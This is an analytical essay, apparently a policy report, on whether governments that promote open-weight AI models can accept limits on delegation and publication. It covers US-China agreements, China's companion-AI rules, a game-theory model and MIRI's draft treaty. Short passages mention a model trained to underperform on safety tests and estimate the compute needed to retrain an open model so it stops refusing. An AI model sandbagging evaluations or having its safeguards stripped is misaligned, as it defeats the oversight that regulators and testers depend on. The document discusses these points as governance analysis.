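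Independence could help a government that relies on open models enforce limits on delegation to AI. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) argues that dependence on foreign technology has visibly limited the EU's ability to enforce its own digital laws. A regulator will hesitate to punish the only company that can keep its country's hospitals running, but has less to fear if the hospitals run their own copies of the model.

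Many governments would still struggle to carry out inspections. The Stanford memo finds a wide gap between national AI strategies and the money and expertise available to implement them, and a state that can't staff its model project may not have people to check its banks either. One possible remedy is what the memo calls a "third stack", in which middle powers agree on common standards for buying and deploying AI and pool their purchasing power. Those standards could include a requirement to record who approved each decision, so Chile wouldn't have to design its own. But the members would find it hard to act together, and Washington might see the coalition as a threat and offer countries separate deals to stay out.

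## What governments have agreed about human control and open models

Any joint limit on AI would probably have to start with the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. By the end of the third meeting, they had set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The US treasury secretary also announced an agreement about military decisions, but China's published account of the November meeting does not mention it.

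### The September dialogue and incident channel

AI was a minor topic at the Trump-Xi summit in May. The two leaders talked about regulating it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Officials held the Trump administration's first AI dialogue with China in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) observes that Beijing was meanwhile courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

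Each government published its own list of results from the visit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next meeting in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

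The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's foreign ministry still wrote "AI" the next day. The discrepancy, though small, is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what the other accepted, a caution that became more important in November.

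A promise to exchange views requires little more of a government than meeting. The incident channel is more concrete, but Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. China's foreign ministry did not define one either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Even under that definition, each government would have to judge for itself what counts as a threat.

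Published weights make it harder to define what the channel covers. If criminals in a third country downloaded Kimi K3, retrained it and used it to disable a hospital's computers in Ohio, Moonshot would have no record of the attack, and Chinese officials would probably first hear of it from the Americans. Neither government has said whether it would report incidents involving models that its companies published, or only those involving systems on its own territory. The channel could still be useful, because American officials could ask whether the Chinese state was behind the attack before deciding how to respond.

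The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. In the Chinese account reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But China's list of results contains no joint measure against misuse, except perhaps the incident channel.

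The administration also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

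The two presidents met again on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" on the sidelines. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention any such talks.

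According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the same account, Xinhua writes that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it attributes the remark about AI only to Xi and doesn't report Trump saying anything on the subject. The remark is therefore best read as a Chinese proposal, and it repeats what Xi had already said in his July speech.

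Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The same day, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rejecting global regulation is compatible with agreeing to joint guardrails, because a deal between two governments is not global. Together, the two positions suggest that the US would want any guardrails to be bilateral, which would give countries such as Poland and Indonesia no say in them.

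The most specific claim came a day later from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
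- nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

These rules would allow different things. The Phalanx gun on American warships has an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming missile and fires at it by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. The first rule would forbid this mode, but the second probably would not, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The third would allow a general to approve an offensive in the morning and let software choose every target for the rest of the day.

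"Involved" is also a low standard. An officer who has 20 seconds to accept a list of targets and the bank employee who has 43 seconds per loan refusal are both involved in those decisions.

The evidence that China agreed to any of this is thin. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI, so it would not contradict Chinese officials if they later denied the agreement. Bessent made the claim while listing the achievements of the president's trip, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Xi could still plausibly have said something of the kind, because he had agreed to a similar but narrower statement two years earlier.

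The military understanding is a low bar, "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation" according to Thorbecke, but it is the only one of the year's US-China statements that would reserve a particular kind of decision for people.

Open models make little difference to whether the two armies could keep such an agreement. Either army can run a model, open or closed, on a classified network, and neither would show its rival how it selects targets. Checking compliance would be about as difficult if nobody had published weights. Published weights matter more for armed groups and other states, none of which has promised anything. Bessent complained in the interview about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems, but the best defence he offered was for American labs to keep their technological lead, which requires nothing of China.

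### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The earlier statement came from a meeting between Xi and President Biden in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The sentence on nuclear weapons is fairly clear because it is narrow. A country would break it by building a system that could decide on a launch by itself, but not by using AI to advise the person who decides. If a warning system reports that missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still decides whether to launch, but based on information that software has selected.

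Biden and Xi set up no inspections, and their statement was not a treaty. It may not need much checking, because few leaders want to give up the power to start a nuclear war. (Fear of a surprise attack can push the other way. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.)

Bessent's agreement, if it exists, would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. The temptation to cheat is much greater there, because a commander whose software picks targets in seconds has an advantage over one who waits for an officer to review each target. The broader promise therefore needs more verification than the nuclear one, but the written record of it is weaker.

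The table compares all these commitments. None of them mentions open models.

| Commitment | Who must keep it | What would break it | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch (2024) | Both states | Letting a system decide to launch | No agreed method |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both states | Refusing to meet | It would know |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both states | Unclear, because neither has defined an incident | Only by learning of the incident some other way |
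| AI "always under human control" (November 2026) | Nobody yet; Xi proposed it | Xi did not define control | No method proposed |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Nobody yet | Trump gave no details | No method proposed |
| People involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Both armed forces, if China confirms it | Depends on which of Bessent's wordings applies | No method proposed |

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were expected to take up much of their time. The United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's report on the September deal.

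Thorbecke expects more from self-interest than from an accord between the two governments, and some evidence from China supports her view. In an analysis she cites, only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases since 2021 came with a safety report from the developer. In autumn 2026, however, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. In September, Chinese officials added loss of control to the risks in the country's AI safety framework.

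A safety laboratory in Shanghai also tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. American researchers could repeat those tests without asking anyone in China, because they can download the models. If the two countries agreed on what a model must not be able to do, published weights would make compliance easier to check, but they would not help anyone find out which decisions an army or a bank had delegated to the model.

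### Human oversight and openness in multilateral texts

Larger groups of governments have endorsed both human oversight and open models, sometimes in the same document. The clearest case is the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of a wider political declaration. In the compact, governments count open AI models among "digital public goods", along with open-source software and open data. They promise to develop and spread "safe and secure" digital public goods and to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

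The text does not discuss how the two promises fit together. It comes closest with the phrase "safe and secure", which implies that some open models might not be.

Whether the promises conflict depends on who is supposed to oversee the model. An organisation using an open model can do so. A bank, for example, can download PLLuM and have its own staff review its decisions. Oversight by the developer is almost impossible once the model is published. The Compact does not specify who is responsible, so a government can support both promises without giving anything up. The Compact is also not a treaty, and no inspector checks whether governments keep to it.

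At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a looser statement calling for AI that is, among other things, open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain declined to sign. "Open" here does not necessarily mean published weights, and the signatories did not reserve any decisions for people. France sponsored a separate declaration at the summit on keeping human control over weapons that use AI, but far fewer countries joined it.

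The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, which is also voluntary. The governments supported open-source AI applications, where appropriate, as a way to help useful AI spread, and relied largely on voluntary industry measures for security. This may help explain why a US administration so hostile to global governance was willing to join.

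The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings the two subjects closest together. In the August 2025 resolution that created it, the General Assembly included human oversight of AI systems and the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models among the topics for governments to discuss. The Assembly listed these as separate topics and did not ask governments to consider whether one affects the other. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and asked the co-chairs for a summary, which does not oblige any government to act.

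The General Assembly limited the dialogue to non-military uses of AI, which excludes the only area where the US and China have named decisions that people must make. For civilian uses, governments have promised oversight without specifying which decisions need it or who must provide it. An American insurer could download K3.1 Pro and let it reject claims with no employee involved, and neither the insurer nor the US government would be breaking any of these commitments.

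## Which limits a government that promotes open models could accept

A government that promotes open models can still accept some limits on AI, depending on whom they bind. A limit might forbid developers to publish certain weights, or require them to keep certain abilities out of a model during training. It might also bind companies that offer AI services to the public, organisations that use AI in their own work, or the state itself. The table compares these five kinds of limit with the open-weight strategies of the United States, China and the countries that depend on models from elsewhere.

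| Limit on | United States | China | Dependent countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Clashes: American models can't become world standards if nobody may publish them | Clashes: companies win foreign users by publishing, though officials are building a licensing system that could enforce a limit | Clashes most: they would lose their source of new models and their fallback |
| Abilities trained in | Little clash if the limit covers only attack skills and binds Chinese developers too | Little clash: Moonshot already filters out some attack skills, and Beijing wants to ban exports of malicious-code technology | Little clash, though they would lose some tools for defending their own networks |
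| Hosted services | No clash: the weights stay public | No clash: the rules of July 2026 left open releases alone | No clash: they can regulate services at home and still download models |
| Organisations that use AI | No clash with open weights, but one with the "try-first" culture the White House wants | No clash with open weights, but one with the AI Plus targets | No clash: the EU already has such rules, though poorer states may lack inspectors |
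| The state's own use | No clash: an army can obey the limit with any model, and its objections would be military | No clash, for the same reason | No clash: a ministry that runs its own model also keeps its own records |

Only a limit on publishing models clashes directly with all three strategies. The governments could accept a limit on what open models can do, as long as it stays narrow. They can do without open models that write malicious code. But people download a model largely because it can plan long tasks and use many tools, so a limit on those abilities would amount to a ban on publishing good models.

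The last two rows include the rules that most directly keep decisions with people, such as requiring a person to approve loan refusals or missile strikes. Governments have many reasons to resist these rules, but nearly all of those reasons would still apply if every model were closed.

### China's rules on humanlike services

China tried out a limit on hosted services in July 2026. Its internet regulator and four other agencies had written rules for AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual girlfriend or a chatbot modelled on a dead parent. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the providers' main duties:

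- They may not foster emotional dependence or manipulate users into decisions against their own interests.
- They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must assess the service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

Fines stop at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but regulators can also order a provider to end the service.

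The rules also forbid providers from making it a goal of the service to replace people's social contacts. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar worry, that AI might take over the human part of culture. But the rules exempt work assistants and customer service, so they don't interfere with AI Plus.

Tencent removed the user-made characters from its Yuanbao app on June 30. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did the same by July 15, the day the rules took effect. Doubao had more than 8 million such characters in 2024. On August 14, Alibaba published the weights of a new model, Qwen3.8-27B, under a standard permissive licence (eWeek, 2026). The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months.

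Alibaba could do both because the rules cover only services offered to the public in China. They do not apply to someone who downloads Qwen3.8-27B and tells it to play a lost boyfriend. The model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so a well-equipped laptop can run it.

The same boundary leaves out most delegation within organisations. Latham & Watkins think internal use would probably fall outside the new rules, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly exempt companies and institutions that use the technology without offering it to the public. The bank in Chengdu that lets K3.1 Pro reject applicants is outside both sets of rules, so China would need a separate rule for banks.

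It is unclear how much of the shutdown the rules caused. In *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, Lv (2026) writes that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. But Doubao told users only of "product function adjustments", according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026) points out that the companies also removed study helpers and copywriters, which the rules exempt, and argues that user-made characters cost a lot to moderate and earned very little. Companies might resist rules much more strongly if they threatened a profitable service.

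Enforcement was also uneven. Smaller companion apps kept running, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, one woman describes paying another platform to recreate the character she had lost, and a student searched several platforms for a substitute. None of the users quoted mentions running a downloaded model. The interviews are too few to show how many people did, but most probably stay on hosted services because they are convenient. A rule on services can therefore affect most of the public even when anyone can download the weights.

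### A game between two publishers

Limits on publishing are harder to agree on, and a simple game with invented numbers helps explain why. Two states each decide whether to let their companies publish a very capable model. A state that publishes alone gains 4 in users and influence. If both publish, they split the users and gain 2 each. If one or both publish, criminals everywhere can download the model, so each state suffers harm *h*. If neither publishes, each gets 0.

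| Harm *h* | Both hold back | One publishes alone | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 each | Publisher −2, other −6 | −4 each |
| 3 | 0 each | Publisher 1, other −3 | −1 each |
| 1 | 0 each | Publisher 3, other −1 | 1 each |

When *h* is 6, each state does best by copying the other. If the other holds back, holding back yields 0 and publishing yields −2. If the other publishes, the harm is already done, and publishing too reduces the loss from 6 to 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither state would want to break an agreement that it expected the other to keep.

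Agreement is difficult because each state has to trust the other to hold back. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is then −6(1 − *p*) from holding back and −2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from publishing, so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. More generally, for any *h* above 4, *p* must exceed 2/(*h* − 2), so agreement gets easier as the danger grows. At *h* = 10, *p* only has to be above one quarter.

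When *h* is 3, a state does better by publishing whatever the other state does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't publish, and −1 instead of −3 if the other does. Both states therefore publish and end up at −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone won't solve it, but a penalty would if it took more from a lone publisher than the 1 it gains.

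Repetition might also solve the problem. Suppose each generation of models is a new round, and a state that publishes once can never again expect the other to hold back. A state that cheats by publishing then gets 1 in the first round and −1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if the state values each round at least half as much as the one before.

When *h* is 1, the states prefer publishing together to holding back together, so they have no reason to agree on a limit. A limit benefits them only if *h* is above 2, and a state no longer gains by cheating on it when *h* is above 4.

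The United States and China currently act as though the harm were low, since both exempt published models from some of their rules on advanced AI. They might also disagree about how much harm each would suffer. If the United States put its own harm at 6 and China put its own at 1, China would publish regardless of what the United States did. The United States would then publish too, leaving it at −4 and China at 1. Both would do better if the United States gave China something worth between 3 and 4 to hold back, perhaps access to chips, though any American president would find that hard to defend.

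The game leaves out the companies, which may publish or withhold a model whatever their government prefers. But it does capture one advantage of a limit on publishing: cheating is easy to see, because anyone can download the model. A state could still claim that somebody had leaked it.

Limits on delegation are different because a country can benefit from them even if no other country adopts them. If a Chinese bank lets AI refuse loans without human review, most of the applicants harmed are in China, so China gets most of the benefit of a rule against this. It would need an international agreement mainly where rivals gain an advantage by acting faster, as in the military and export industries. But one state can't easily tell whether another has automated its army.

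### Third states

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose efforts they depend on. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, the country that did least. The disease could return to every other country until the last one had stopped its spread, so rich countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones.

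Protection from a dangerous open model also requires every capable state to hold back, because one release is enough to cause the harm. If *h* is 6 and a third state publishes while the United States and China do not, those two each lose 6, and either could reduce its loss by publishing as well. The risk grows with the number of capable states. If each has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 77 percent for five states and 60 percent for ten.

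Countries have less incentive to limit open models than they had to eliminate smallpox. A country that eliminated smallpox protected its own people, and poverty and war held back the last countries to do so more than any wish to keep the virus. But the last state willing to publish a strong open model would have all the users of such models to itself. Barrett treats agreements to refrain from an action as a separate problem of mutual restraint. A limit on publishing combines that problem with the weakest-link problem, in which one country can undo the efforts of the rest.

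Limits on AI would need fewer countries to cooperate than smallpox eradication did, however. Somalia, which had the last natural case of smallpox, could not train a model like Kimi K3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years.

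That would give the two governments time to persuade or pressure the others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence could work without every country joining, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The argument is plausible for new models, since even Mistral trained Large 4 on American chips. But such an agreement would do much less about models already published, which any country can host.

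### Nuclear energy and encryption as precedents

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, both promotes and limits nuclear technology. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to cooperate in developing it. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties and more than 700 monitored facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea joined and then left, but there are probably fewer nuclear states than there would have been without the treaty.

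Governments that promote open models could make a similar bargain. A country might get good models and help using them, and in return let inspectors check that people still make certain decisions in its banks and ministries.

Inspectors can't account for copies of a model the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. If a plant received 100 kilograms of plutonium and can show only 92, it has to explain the missing eight, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. But copying a model leaves the original in place, so a ministry could show an inspector its one registered copy of K3.1 Pro while running 50 others, and nothing would be missing. Inspectors would have to count something scarcer, such as chips or the employees who are supposed to approve decisions.

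The history of encryption is less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict publication. In the 1990s, the US government strictly limited exports of strong encryption software. Foreign companies sold it anyway, American companies complained of lost business, and some judges held that source code was speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of the limits. Companies could now export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and programmers could post source code online for free if they told the government where to find it. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned, and some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

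Under China's draft export controls, developers of open models would file with the government and automatically receive a licence. A government that promotes open models can accept this kind of limit because it learns what its companies are publishing without stopping them.

The comparison with encryption holds only once a model is public, when officials can no more recall its weights than they could recall encryption code. American controls on encryption withheld very little, because a good programmer abroad could write strong encryption from a published description. Rebuilding K3 from a description would take a great many chips and a vast amount of training data, but anyone who downloads a copy gets the finished model. Stopping the first copy from getting out therefore denies others something valuable, at least until another developer publishes an equally good model.

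### What MIRI's draft treaty does about open weights

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, so their treaty mainly restricts training. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Mistral's Large 4 very probably took more than ten times the maximum, so the treaty would end the training of frontier models, open or closed.

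The draft limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues accept that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using" weights that are already public, but think a treaty could prevent large modifications.

The limit would let a team train K3 on about 160 billion more tokens, assuming roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. The Polish team that wants to add 150 billion tokens of local text could do so, but only with American and Chinese inspectors in its data centre. A country that chose open weights to avoid depending on those two governments would be unlikely to welcome these inspections.

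The limit would not protect a model's safeguards. Retraining K3 on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the amount that has to be reported.

The treaty would, however, bring the largest self-hosted models back under observation. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. By Nvidia's ratings, the eight GB300 chips that K3 needs together exceed that limit. But inspectors would be looking for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. A bank could use an AI in a monitored facility to refuse 2,000 applicants, and an inspector who observed this could still correctly report that the bank was complying with the treaty.

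Neither the United States nor China could accept this treaty while racing to train better models, and the proposal acknowledges that the political will does not exist. Some of the preparatory steps it suggests are more realistic. The two countries could agree on standards for testing whether open-weight models help people make biological weapons, or jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes. Testing standards might delay an occasional release, but a promise about uses would not restrict publication.

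In September 2024 the United States and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that requires its parties to have adequate oversight of the AI systems that public authorities use. A ministry has the same duties whether its model is open or closed. But the United States and the EU were able to sign the convention partly because it requires so little. It is loosely worded, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and makes an exception for national security.

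### A limit above the published level

Governments might find it easier to restrict only models more capable than those already public. People could keep using the models they have, and inspectors would not need to search for copies. The capability level at which governments set the limit would determine how soon it affected publishers.

If governments set the limit at the level of the best open model, it would affect the next strong release. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, so publishers would probably feel the limit within a few months. If governments set it at the level of the best closed model, publishers would have about three to seven months before they reached it, based on the measured lag between open and closed models. That would make the agreement easier to sign but perhaps harder to keep, because companies would first have to make a real sacrifice when they had a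 finished model and customers waiting for it.

How long the limit protected anyone would depend on who else could train a model above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a limit binding only American companies would offer protection for around six months, and that one also binding Chinese companies might do so for a couple of years. For protection to last longer, other capable states would have to join, and even then training would keep getting cheaper.

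Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Mistral used 4,000 chips for about two months to train Large 4. If the yearly decline continued at that rate, a developer could train an equally good model in the same time with about 1,300 of those chips after one year, 150 after three and 16 after five. A model that needed three times as much computing power to train would reach each of those chip counts about a year later. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

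By then, a limit enforced through large data centres would miss many developers. Scher and colleagues propose slowing the trend by banning some AI research, but a government that publishes models so that researchers can improve them would find such a ban very hard to accept.

Governments could instead let the limit rise whenever someone outside the agreement published a better open model. Members would never have to stay behind a country that refused to join, so the agreement would be much easier to accept. But one outside release would free every member to publish models up to the new level. The Biden administration's Diffusion rule would have loosened in a similar way with each larger open release.

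Any such limit would also require testing models before publication. Özcan and colleagues propose opening models in stages, as developers produce evidence that they can manage the risks, but note that governments have no common standard for deciding when there is enough evidence. A company might also train a model to do badly on the test. Testers could check for this by briefly retraining the model and seeing whether its score jumped.

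A limit above the published level could give network defenders more time. It would not affect routine delegation, such as processing loan applications, because models below the limit can already do that work.

### Auditing large organisations whatever model they run

One reason to worry less about open weights is that the organisations that matter most are easy to find. Banks, hospitals and ministries have addresses, accounts and staff, so a state can audit their decisions without knowing which model they use. Such audits will become more important as companies move to models they run themselves. Fortune reported in July 2026 that companies were adopting Chinese open models partly to keep sensitive data on their own machines.

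Ordinary auditing methods can detect skipped human review even when it is infrequent. Suppose a bank skips human review for 5 percent of its loan refusals, and each of those files contains some trace of the omission, such as an approval recorded while the employee was on holiday. An auditor who checks 60 refusals at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such file.

The auditor can't tell from the files whether an employee approves everything without reading it, but might find out by planting test cases. The auditor could slip in applications that the model has been set up to refuse for an absurd reason, such as an income with a missing zero, and count how many of these refusals the employees catch. If they approve 19 of 20, the bank's human approval is a formality. Neither checking files nor planting cases requires access to the model's weights or a provider's logs.

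AI may weaken the link between an organisation's size and its influence. Three people with a downloaded model might one day process as many loans as a bank with 300 employees, and they could close the business and start again under another name. A state could respond by defining large organisations by how many people their decisions affect. China's rules on humanlike services already do something similar, with thresholds based on users rather than employees. Even a small lender also has to move money and collect debts, which leaves records at other companies.

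Checking compliance in other countries is harder. French auditors can examine French banks, but China would be very unlikely to let them plant cases in a Chinese ministry. An international agreement would have to rely on national auditors whose methods other states could inspect, or on visits to a few agreed sites. The objection is therefore strong for rules within a country but much weaker for agreements between rivals. Closed models would not make those agreements much easier to verify, because a state could order its own providers to hide their logs.

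### Open weights as a way to spread power

Supporters of open models can also argue that publishing weights reduces disempowerment. If three companies controlled the only capable models, they and their governments could decide who may use AI and on what terms. Published weights let a small firm, a city or a trade union run its own model. Scher and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, but they propose stopping anyone from building one.

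Open weights reduce dependence on a supplier, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that does not require a monopoly. If 1,000 lenders each run their own copy of K3.1 Pro, no single company controls lending, but there may be no loan officers left at any of them. Competition could lead lenders to replace their officers sooner, because any lender that kept them would have higher costs. Publishing weights also doesn't distribute chips evenly, so a company with 10,000 accelerators can run many more copies than a union with eight.

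An open model would have given the student in Sixth Tone's article more power over ByteDance without making her less reliant on AI. She had talked to her character on Doubao for more than five hours a day, and she lost him because ByteDance controlled the service. If she had run an open model at home, no company could have taken him away, but she would also have had no reminder after two hours and nobody checking whether she was becoming dependent.

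Open weights can still help people challenge decisions that organisations have delegated to AI. If a bank uses an unaltered public model to refuse loans and has to disclose its instructions, a consumer group can download the same model, change an applicant's name or postcode and see whether the answer changes. With a closed model, the group would need the provider's permission and might be testing a newer version. But finding an unfair refusal does the applicant little good unless someone at the bank still has the authority to reverse it.
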